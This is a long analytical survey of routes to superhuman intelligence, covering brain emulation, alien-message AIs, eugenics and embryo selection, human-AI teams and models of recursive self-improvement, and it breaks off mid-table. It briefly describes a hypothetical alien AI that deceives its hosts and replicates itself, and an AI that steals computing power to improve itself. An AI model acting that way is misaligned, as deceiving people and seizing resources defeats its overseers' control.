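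Moravec expected uploads to improve themselves. He thought a mind running a thousand times faster would soon be bored, so one of the first changes people would make to their own programs would be to delay boredom. Longer trains of thought would need more short-term memory, and remembering a month that felt like most of a century would need more long-term memory. Later, people could exchange skills and memories, until most of each person's memories came from other people.

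Emulating a brain is attractive because it requires so little understanding of how the brain works, but enlarging an emulation's short-term memory requires knowing where that memory is and how it works. Hanson therefore assumed that uploads would stay much like the people they came from. He expected the age of uploads to end when people understood the brain's organisation well enough to change it substantially, or when they developed AI that could compete with them.

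Trial and error could replace some of the missing knowledge. An experimenter could save a copy of an emulation, alter the original, test it, and go back to the saved copy if the change did harm. A test that took a year of the emulation's time would take less than nine hours at a thousand times human speed. This applies Ashby's method of selection to a brain, starting from one that already works. But nearly all changes to a brain are likely to do harm, and each failed version might be a person in distress. Hanson thought someone would probably try crude modifications, including the equivalent of drugs or even torture, if they were effective, though he said he did not recommend it.

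### Whales

A computer could also run a mind that was never human. Good remarked in passing that some whales might be ultraintelligent, and referred readers to his article "The human preserve", then forthcoming in the magazine *Spaceflight*. He did not propose emulating whales. But if some whales are ultraintelligent, the methods developed for emulating human brains could produce a superhuman mind without speeding it up.

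Moravec proposed transferring the minds of other large-brained animals, including dolphins, elephants and whales, some of which have brains many times the size of ours. He wanted to preserve what their species had learned over an evolutionary history as long as ours, and to combine it with human knowledge. He did not claim that these animals were smarter than people.

Good's source was right that some whales have more neurons than people, at least in the cortex. A 2014 count put the number in the long-finned pilot whale's cortex at about 37 billion, roughly twice the human number. But pilot whales have not shown anything like twice the human range of abilities. They may have abilities they have no chance to show in the sea. More probably, the number of neurons is a poor measure of intelligence, just as the number of parts was a poor measure of von Neumann's "complication". Nobody has given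 a good reason to expect an emulated whale to be able to design computers.

### Messages that describe a mind

The remaining source of a more capable mind is extraterrestrial. In the BBC television serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot, and in the novel based on it, astronomers receive a radio message from space that describes a computer and a program to run on it. Turchin summarises the rest of the plot in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. The machine produces a genetic code, which people use to create an intelligent young woman named Andromeda, and she and the computer develop advanced military technology. The main characters realise that the computer is hostile and destroy it, and Andromeda dies.

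Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* is sometimes mentioned alongside it, but the message in the novel describes a device for transporting people, not a mind. Moravec discussed the danger in his nonfiction book *Mind Children*, which, according to Turchin, includes a scenario in which people download an artificial intelligence from space. The AI promises its hosts new opportunities but deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself, and uses the planet's resources to send its description to others. Such a message would work like the tape of von Neumann's machine, and the civilisation that received it would be both constructor and copier.

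Universality is most useful here, because the senders need to know nothing about the receivers' computers. Turchin sets out how such a message might go:

1. A beacon attracts astronomers' attention to a weaker signal that carries more information.
2. Simple pictures, sent line by line like an early television image, teach the receivers some symbols.
3. The symbols describe a very simple computer. A universal machine needs only a handful of instructions.
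4. A long program for that computer follows.
5. Some kind of bait, such as an offer of medical knowledge or of power over rivals, persuades somebody to run it.

People would not have to build the alien computer, since they could emulate it on their own computers. A program also has an advantage over a letter, because after it arrives, it can answer questions immediately. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, treats an interstellar link as a wireless network with extreme delays. A question sent to even the nearest star would take more than eight years to get an answer.

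However, *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018), from the SETI Institute, argues that we would probably understand a real alien message about as well as the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi would have understood a digital television signal. Turchin replies that the senders would want us to understand the message and would design it accordingly. This is reasonable for a message meant for strangers, but not for an intercepted private conversation, and it assumes that the senders guess correctly what we would find easy to understand.

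The size of the program may be a more serious difficulty. Turchin cites Richard Carrigan's estimate that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte, and imagines a signal of 100 bits a second. A gigabyte would then take two and a half years to arrive, but the 8,000 terabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a human brain's neurons and synapses would take about 20 million years. The estimates differ partly because an emulation has to include everything that might matter. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that a person retains only about a billion bits over a lifetime, or about an eighth of a gigabyte. A designed mind could leave out most of what a biological brain needs to function. Even so, Meta's largest Llama 3 model takes up about 800 gigabytes, which would take some 2,000 years to send at the same rate. The senders would need either a much faster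 signal or a program that starts small and learns.

The receivers would also have no safe way to find out what they had been sent. Turchin argues that the messages most likely to reach us are those that get their receivers to pass them on, whatever else the messages do, and he advises against running any alien program. No one has found such a program so far. Such a message could bring a superintelligence to Earth without any human scientist knowing how to make one, but the senders would still have had to get theirs by some other route.

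## Breeding better minds and joining people to machines

In 1962, Good wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, the main hope of an explosive development in science and the arts would come from "specially bred men and women". He added that the limit might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem. In that case, breeding would produce the first superhuman minds, and they would build the ultraintelligent machine.

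For the details, Good recommended an article by R. A. McConnell of the University of Pittsburgh. The article is fiction about a Soviet weapon, and the idea behind it was almost a century old.

### From judicious marriages to Project G

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton argued that since breeders can produce dogs and horses with special powers of running, it should be "quite practicable to produce a highly-gifted race of men by judicious marriages" over several generations. His evidence was that judges, statesmen, scientists and other eminent men had many eminent relatives. But eminent families also give their children money, schooling and connections, and Galton treated a high reputation as a fairly accurate test of high ability. He had argued in an 1865 essay that breeding for intellect need not produce "a sterile or a feeble race", because most great men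 were vigorous and had excellent digestions.

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924), the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought eugenists would get what they wanted by growing embryos outside the body, rather than through the "eugenic official" he mocked, who would march people off to mate with partners chosen by a medical board. He described the method in an imaginary student essay written 150 years later. In the essay, scientists keep a woman's ovary alive in fluid for up to twenty years, collect an egg a month and can fertilise 90 per cent of them. One woman could therefore have about 216 children, so a small number of selected men and women can be the ancestors of the whole next generation.

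The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, wanted couples to use frozen sperm from outstanding men. Time's *Frozen Fatherhood* reported in 1961 that the qualities he hoped to spread included intelligence, courage and "aptness at repartee". He argued that such steps were necessary because medicine was keeping people with defective genes alive to have children.

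*The Absolute Weapon* (McConnell, 1961) has the most detailed plan. Its narrator looks back from 1975 on "Project G", which the Soviet Union began in 1946. Each year the project selects 1,000 married women from volunteers for their scientific aptitude and stamina, and inseminates them with sperm from 1,000 selected men. From 1960 it breeds from the most promising children. The boys only have to donate semen, but the girls must either marry a man from a selected group or bear three children by artificial insemination. Later techniques let a female genius have a child every month through surrogate mothers, and hormones make children as young as three produce eggs and sperm.

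McConnell supported the story with real research, some of which has not held up. He cited the psychologist Robert Tryon, who bred "bright" and "dull" strains of rats by how well they ran a maze. But in 1949 Lloyd Searle tested descendants of these rats on other tasks and found that Tryon had bred for success in his own maze, not for better learning in general. McConnell also relied on twin data from the British psychologist Cyril Burt. After Burt died in 1971, investigators found strong signs that he had made up some of his data. But other twin studies have confirmed that genes account for a large share of the differences in test scores.

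A standard rule of animal breeding shows roughly how fast selective breeding could raise intelligence. The children's average rises by the parents' advantage multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. If only the most intelligent 5% of people become parents, with an average IQ of about 131, and heritability is one half, their children will average about 115. If every generation gains the same amount, the average reaches about 160 after four generations, or a century.

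Breeding cleverer people, unlike breeding racehorses, could form a loop, because cleverer people might be better geneticists. The loop would be very slow, since even a brilliant geneticist has to wait for the next generation to grow up. McConnell's narrator recognizes this problem, which is why the story shortens a generation to about three years.

### What eugenics did

Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and governments soon put the idea into practice, mostly by stopping people from having children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor, disabled or from minorities. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law and later murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. The science was prejudiced from the beginning. Galton's own work included a chapter on "the comparative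 worth of different races", which drew on travellers' unsystematic impressions.

McConnell distinguished this "negative" eugenics, which he called statistically and genetically mistaken, from the "positive" kind that breeds from the gifted. But his own programme forces gifted girls to have children, and inducing puberty in a three-year-old would be child abuse. Coercion is hard to avoid in any scheme that must control who has children with whom for a century.

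Muller's scheme was voluntary. In 1980 the American businessman Robert Graham tried a version of it by opening a sperm bank meant to offer the sperm of Nobel laureates. It led to more than 200 births before it closed in 1999, but no laureate fathered any of the children. Even voluntary schemes raise the question of who decides which people are worth copying, and others expect the resulting children to be geniuses.

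### Stronger slaves or better engines

Ashby thought breeding was the wrong approach for two other reasons. In his 1956 paper, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he pointed to the "absolute emptiness on the right" of a chart of adult IQ scores. Few people score over 150 and nobody over 200, so he concluded that human intellect has limits, as human muscles do. He also compared his own time with ancient Rome. The Romans may well have considered breeding stronger slaves, but heavy work became easy only when James Watt and others tapped the power in nature.

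The empty part of the chart is weak evidence of a biological limit. IQ only ranks people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 77 billion. Fewer than three billion people were alive in 1956, so the chart would be empty above 200 whatever the biological limits were.

Breeding can also push a trait far beyond its range in the starting population. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began choosing maize plants for the oil in their kernels, which was then about 5 per cent. After a hundred generations it was about 20 per cent, more than any plant in the original crop had. The physicist Stephen Hsu applies the same reasoning to people in *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, an article in Nautilus. Many genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence, and nobody has inherited all the favourable ones. He thinks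 an ideal combination could produce IQs of around 1,000, "if the scale were to continue to have meaning".

An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above average, and ranks in a population can't measure someone so far outside it. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) objects that Hsu has no idea what such an IQ means and treats genes as knobs that can be turned up to the maximum. The second objection is more serious, because variants that each help a little in ordinary people might not help, or might do harm, when thousands of them occur together. Still, a small part of Hsu's 900-point gain would be enough to refute Ashby's claim that the chart shows a limit.

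Ashby's comparison with engines has held up much better. Breeding might add 15 IQ points a generation, whereas computers have become billions of times faster since he wrote. His comparison shows that breeding competes poorly with machines, but somebody still had to invent intelligent machines. Good meant his bred geniuses to do that in case ordinary people couldn't.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and parents can choose one without anyone controlling whom they marry. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated how much choosing by genes could raise intelligence. They assumed that a genetic test could predict differences between a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so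 the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would average about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) more than one picked at random.

No test was nearly that good in 2014. A "polygenic score" adds up the small effects of many variants, and the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a new one for intelligence in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company reports that the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings. If siblings' abilities have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, the part the score predicts has a standard deviation of 10.6 × √0.19, or about 4.6 points. The second column of the table gives Shulman and Bostrom's gains, except the figure for five embryos, which follows from their method. The third column uses the accuracy Nucleus reports.

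| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom | Gain with the accuracy Nucleus reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

Selecting the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain, because at the high end even a slightly better embryo is much rarer. A typical IVF cycle produces around five embryos. Turley (2021) adds that embryos with the same two parents differ less than unrelated people do, so polygenic scores are less useful for choosing among them than their performance in the general population suggests.

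Nucleus advertised a 14-point IQ difference from embryo selection, which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who did not use the test would, on average, get an average embryo, so the expected gain is 7 points. That is still above the 6 points that The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimated as the maximum for an ideal score of this kind with ten embryos. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the limit at 9. In practice, the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern estimated that real patients using the scores available in 2016 would have gained less than one point.

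The choice is also unreliable for any particular family. At Nucleus's accuracy, the top-scoring embryo of ten would grow up to be more intelligent than a random one of the other nine only about seven times in ten. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be smartest, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. Some parents pay for it anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported prices of up to $50,000 in August 2025, according to UC Davis.

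None of this comes close to superintelligence. A gain of 11.5 IQ points would take an average child to about the 78th percentile. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that test scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, the population gained about as much in forty years without embryo selection.

### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years. They saw more potential in iterated embryo selection, which compresses many generations into a few years. Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes their steps:

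1. Read the genes of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes add up to something large.

They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 65 points, and ten rounds would add 130. Ten rounds would take about five years, and the child would then need another twenty to grow up. Ordinary breeding, at 15 points a generation, would take about two centuries to gain 130 points.

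The main obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Researchers have done this in mice, and the mice had healthy young. In September 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made 82 eggs that could be fertilised. About 9 per cent of these developed for six days, but they had abnormal chromosomes.

A second problem would remain even if every step worked. A polygenic score summarizes how genes correlate with test results in people who already exist. Nucleus's score predicts results on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Ten rounds of selection would push embryos far outside the range in which anyone had checked the score, and the resulting people might resemble Tryon's rats, which excelled only at the test they were bred for. Nobody could find out until the children grew up, and the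 children would be the ones harmed by any mistake. Their genetic parents would be embryos that were never born, and Shulman and Bostrom warn of inbreeding unless the process starts with many donors.

The greatest disadvantage of this route is that it is slow. Gwern dates the first birth after polygenic selection to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is now six. Good's reason for breeding people was a ceiling on machine progress, but machines have not stopped at that ceiling.

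### Linked brains and a world encyclopaedia

Other writers wanted to join existing minds. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal imagined that people would give up their ageing bodies and keep their brains alive in cylinders, with machines for limbs and senses. The electrical connections that carried signals in and out of one brain could also carry them directly to another. Bernal expected such links to become permanent, until several brains functioned as one compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality, because its internal connections would be denser than those between brains. The compound mind could be practically immortal, since it could replace its members one at a time as they died.

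Bernal did not explain how one brain would understand another's signals. Each brain learns its own way of representing the world, so the pattern of activity that means "horse" in one person would mean nothing in particular in another. People already solve this problem with language, but language is slow.

H. G. Wells proposed joining minds through shared knowledge, without altering brains. The essays in his *World Brain* (1938) call for a permanent encyclopaedia that experts would continually revise, with microfilm copies so that a student anywhere could consult it. He hoped it would give humanity a common understanding of the world and so help to prevent war. The internet now provides most of the technology such an encyclopaedia needs, but readers still have to find the relevant knowledge and think about it to solve a problem.

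### Tools that help to build better tools

In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his technical work and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For instance, he spent hours plotting graphs that he then understood in seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work. He hoped this partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

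Licklider's own figure implies that a computer that did all the preparatory work instantly would make the whole process at most 6.7 times as fast, because the remaining 15 per cent of the time is spent thinking. A larger gain requires a computer that also does some of the thinking. Licklider accepted that machines might eventually think better without people. He regarded the partnership as an interim stage that might last ten years or five hundred, and expected it to be the most creative period in intellectual history.

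Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the same hope into a research programme. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats a person's ability as belonging to a system made up of the person and their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. If all pencils were that clumsy, he argued, people would write less and organise their thoughts differently. Better tools should have the opposite effect. He knew Ashby's work and thought "intelligence amplification" was a suitable name for his goal of using tools, interfaces or organisation to increase what people can do intellectually.

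Engelbart wanted his first users to be computer programmers, especially his own team, because they made the tools. A better text editor helps them write the next editor, which helps them write the one after that. He called this "bootstrapping". By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, linked documents, and two people in different cities editing the same text on their screens.

This loop is recursive even though no machine in it improves itself. People design every change, but each improvement makes the system of people and tools better at producing the next. Good's loop has the same form, with a machine as the designer. Each pass through Good's loop replaces the whole designer with a better one, whereas Engelbart's programmers keep the same brains.

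Suppose the first version of a team's tools takes a year to develop, and each version makes the team 10 per cent faster at developing the next. The versions take 12 months, then 10.9, then 9.9, and infinitely many would fit into 11 years. But if six of the original 12 months go on things that tools can't speed up, such as deciding what to build and learning to use it, every version takes at least six months, and progress settles to a steady pace.

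People are also bad at judging whether their tools help. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. In a follow-up with newer tools, returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. Some developers would no longer take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the true saving may have been larger.

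### Vinge's easier road

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on human intelligence should be easier than first understanding it and then recreating all of it in a machine. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, designing networks that would make a group work as a "combination organism", and treating the whole internet as a joint tool.

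The argument overlooks an advantage of starting from scratch. An engineer who builds on a brain is limited by the brain's speed, memory and narrow channels for input and output. AI researchers also didn't have to work out what people are, because they could train large networks on what people had written.

Vinge also discussed wiring computers into the brain. He thought that 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had had strokes, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. In 2024 the first person with a Neuralink implant, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, moved a cursor at about 8 bits a second. This has transformed what he can do, but it is no faster than a hand on a mouse. A faster connection might not help a healthy person much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, however much their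 senses take in. If they are right, the brain is the bottleneck, and a faster connection would mostly carry information that the person had no time to consider.

Vinge had hoped that this route would be clearly safer, but he was disappointed. He thought that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite" with the competitive instincts humans evolved through fighting, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

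### Are two minds better than the better one?

All these proposals assume that a combination can be more intelligent than its best member. In one sense this is obvious, because no single person could design and build a computer chip. The assumption is harder to justify for questions that the best member could answer alone.

If three people each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If one is instead right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the average is still 70. The majority is then right 79 per cent of the time, and the group would do better to let the best member decide. If all three always make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing. Groups therefore gain from having members who are about equally good and fail in different ways, or from knowing whom to trust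 on each question.

Chess followed this pattern. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of teams with grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found the same thing more generally. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

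A medical experiment shows how people using a language model can do worse than the model alone. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Users left out important symptoms and often ignored the right answer when a model gave it.

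Results are better when the task is to create something. In a 2025 paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, judges rated pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A second person therefore added almost nothing to the average once AI was available, though pairs with AI did produce more of the very best ideas. The experiment didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the people improved on it.

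### Machines that merge

Good thought that machines would work out for themselves how to communicate, probably in a hierarchy. He imagined the first American and Soviet machines merging, and called this a possible route to world government. He also wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because separate ones might come into conflict.

These two expectations are hard to reconcile. The United Nations would hardly be needed if the machines would join of their own accord, and one can't rely on them to join if they might fight. Machines built to defeat each other have no obvious reason to merge. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, the American and Soviet computers do link up and use their combined power to rule both countries.

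Part of Good's technical prediction has come true. Language models usually exchange text, the "slow medium" he wanted machines to avoid. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network for each pair of models to translate one model's internal state into the other's, so that the second could use what the first had computed without reading any words. This is close to what Bernal wanted for brains. The pairs were on average 8.5 to 10.5 per cent more accurate than single models. They were also 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and took about half as long.

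Even when its members communicate quickly, whether a group does better than an individual depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving them all the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Ashby's distinction between problems that can be divided into parts and those that can't applies to teams as well.

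More computing power explains some of the most impressive results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own research test, but such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. In another Anthropic test, the amount of text used alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

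Teams of agents also fail to make good use of their best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested groups in which one agent knew more than the rest. The groups did up to 38 per cent worse than their expert, even when told who the expert was, because the agents compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. A 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of a single model would presumably share errors even more often, so a million of them could do a huge amount of work and still all miss the same thing.

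## How these routes compare with later accounts of recursive self-improvement

A million copies of one model can do a great deal of research even if they share the same blind spots. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff based a forecast on this kind of growth in numbers. He imagined about ten thousand machines, each roughly as capable as one human scientist, joining the people whose research makes computers cheaper.

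Solomonoff expected researchers first to find a general theory of problem solving, then to build a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and another that could read almost any English text. A few years later, he expected a machine to match a person in several fields. He therefore expected useful self-improvement to begin below the human level, though attempts so far had gone poorly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several areas but couldn't find good rules of thumb for its own use.

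### Solomonoff's equation

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on machine scientists. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Money buys machine scientists at the going price, and the price falls at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. In 1985 it was halving about every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the equations give

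d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The square appears because a bigger community makes the price of machines fall faster, and cheaper machines make the community grow faster. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite within a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if one year's spending, at the starting price, buys the equivalent of the whole human community (*R* = 1). It takes 11.1 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth, so a hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long.

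Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on makes *R* equal to 0.1, so growth would become infinite around 2036. Most of the growth would come at the end. The community would take more than five years to double, nearly ten to grow tenfold, and only about another year to reach a hundred times its original size.

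Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely. He compared its effect to receiving the inventions of the past hundred years, from relativity to computers, in a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, likewise suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

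His budget now looks tiny. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a dozen researchers would spend $10 million in a year.

No machine in Solomonoff's equations becomes cleverer than a human scientist. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the idea of a "speed explosion", in which faster processors design still faster ones, but adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion". "Population explosion" fits the equations better. However, Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that one large machine would accomplish much more than the same computing power divided among separate scientists, because its parts could communicate in full detail.

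### Another route, or what happens after any of them

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhuman, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge left self-improvement off the list because he expected it to follow. He thought that once superhuman minds of any kind drove progress, they would create still more intelligent ones, in less and less time.

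Vinge thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence. The strength of that reason depends on whether the routes would fail together. If each of four routes has a 30 per cent chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is only 30 per cent. Vinge said that three of his four routes depend on better hardware. In the failure he described, engineers would be unable to automate the design of new hardware, performance would level off in the early 2000s, and a golden age would also be the end of progress.

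Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes five paths because it counts whole brain emulation separately from other AI. The other three are better biological brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom discusses self-improvement mainly in a later chapter about how fast a system near the human level would advance. He calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving the system by how hard the system is to improve. The system itself starts to contribute most of that effort at a point he calls the "crossover". His definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* had already left open what kind of thing a superintelligence is.

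Chalmers explains why some routes might never get that far. An "extendible" method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. A learning program is probably extendible, because its designers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, since, as he points out, doing it better doesn't make the children geniuses. Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. An emulated scientist might discover an extendible method, but further gains would then come from that method rather than from emulation.

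Chalmers also considers enhancing existing human brains. An enhanced person might find further enhancements that nobody else could, which would start a loop. But he expects biological brains to run into limits of speed and structure, so he thinks this could at best be the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

Other accounts treat self-improvement as a route in its own right. Minsky's program could begin below the human level and improve itself past it. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four routes. The disagreement is partly about whether self-improvement starts before or after a machine first surpasses people. It starts after if people build the first superhuman mind and that mind then designs a better one, but before if a program that is worse than people at most things improves its own design until it surpasses them.

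### Yudkowsky and the atomic pile

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the dispute into a question about returns on investment. The question was how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and how much more it gains when it uses that added intelligence to improve itself again.

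He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. On average, each neutron in the pile led to 1.0006 new ones, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same distinction matters for AI, because improvements to software can take effect almost at once, while those that need a new chip factory come late.

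In one of the three possibilities Yudkowsky describes, each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement, and the process fizzles out. Suppose an AI's gains grow only as the logarithm of the effort it invests, so that a million researchers as able as John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one. An effort of 1,000 units then yields a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises the total return only to 6.915.

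If the factor is slightly above one, AI speeds up the whole economy without any single system pulling far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would double in one to twelve months. If the factor is well above one, an AI improves its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and becomes far more capable before anyone has to build a factory.

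Yudkowsky leans towards the last possibility. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could. But the evolutionary record is only indirect evidence about engineering, and Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

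### The routes side by side

The table compares the routes by what each improves and how. It leaves out messages from space, which would only deliver a mind someone else had already made.

| Route | What improves | What does the improving | Source of the gain | What limits the rate | Do results speed up the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's machines | Machines in general | Inventors and buyers | Keeping the more useful designs | How fast people can invent and build | Yes, since machines help to make machines |
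| Self-reproducing machines | Their number, and perhaps their design | Copying, accidents and selection | Rare useful accidents that spread | Length of a generation, parts and energy | Numbers do, but intelligence need not |
| Selection amplifiers and evolved programs | Answers and programs | A search, with a test that people choose | Rejecting bad candidates | Number and cost of the tests | Only if the search improves its own method |
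| Child machines | Knowledge, skill and size | Teachers, texts, practice and engineers | Experience and more hardware | Computing power and good lessons | Only if the pupil helps to teach or design |
| Whole brain emulation | Speed and number of minds | Engineers with faster computers | Abilities the brain already had | Scanning and computing power | Only if emulations do the research |
| Breeding and embryo selection | Inherited ability | People who choose parents or embryos | Existing genetic variation | Time to grow up | Slightly, after decades |
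| Tools and joined minds | What a group can do | Mostly people | Better tools and communication | Human thinking time | Yes, if the tools help to build tools |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI's ability to design AI | AI, at first with people | Each designer is better than the last | Difficulty of the next step, computing, experiments | Yes, by definition |

Several routes turn into recursive self-improvement once the minds they produce start working on the methods used to create them. An emulated neuroscientist can improve emulation, and a child machine can write a better learning program. This supports Vinge's view of self-improvement as a later stage. But a route could still reach superintelligence without this if people could extend it far enough by themselves.

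### One equation for all of them

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Let *I* be intelligence, with a starting value of 1, and suppose that it grows according to

d*I*/d*t* = *kI ʳ*

*k* sets the initial speed, and *r* describes how strongly intelligence helps produce more intelligence. The table gives *I* for *k* = 0.1 per year.

| Years | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
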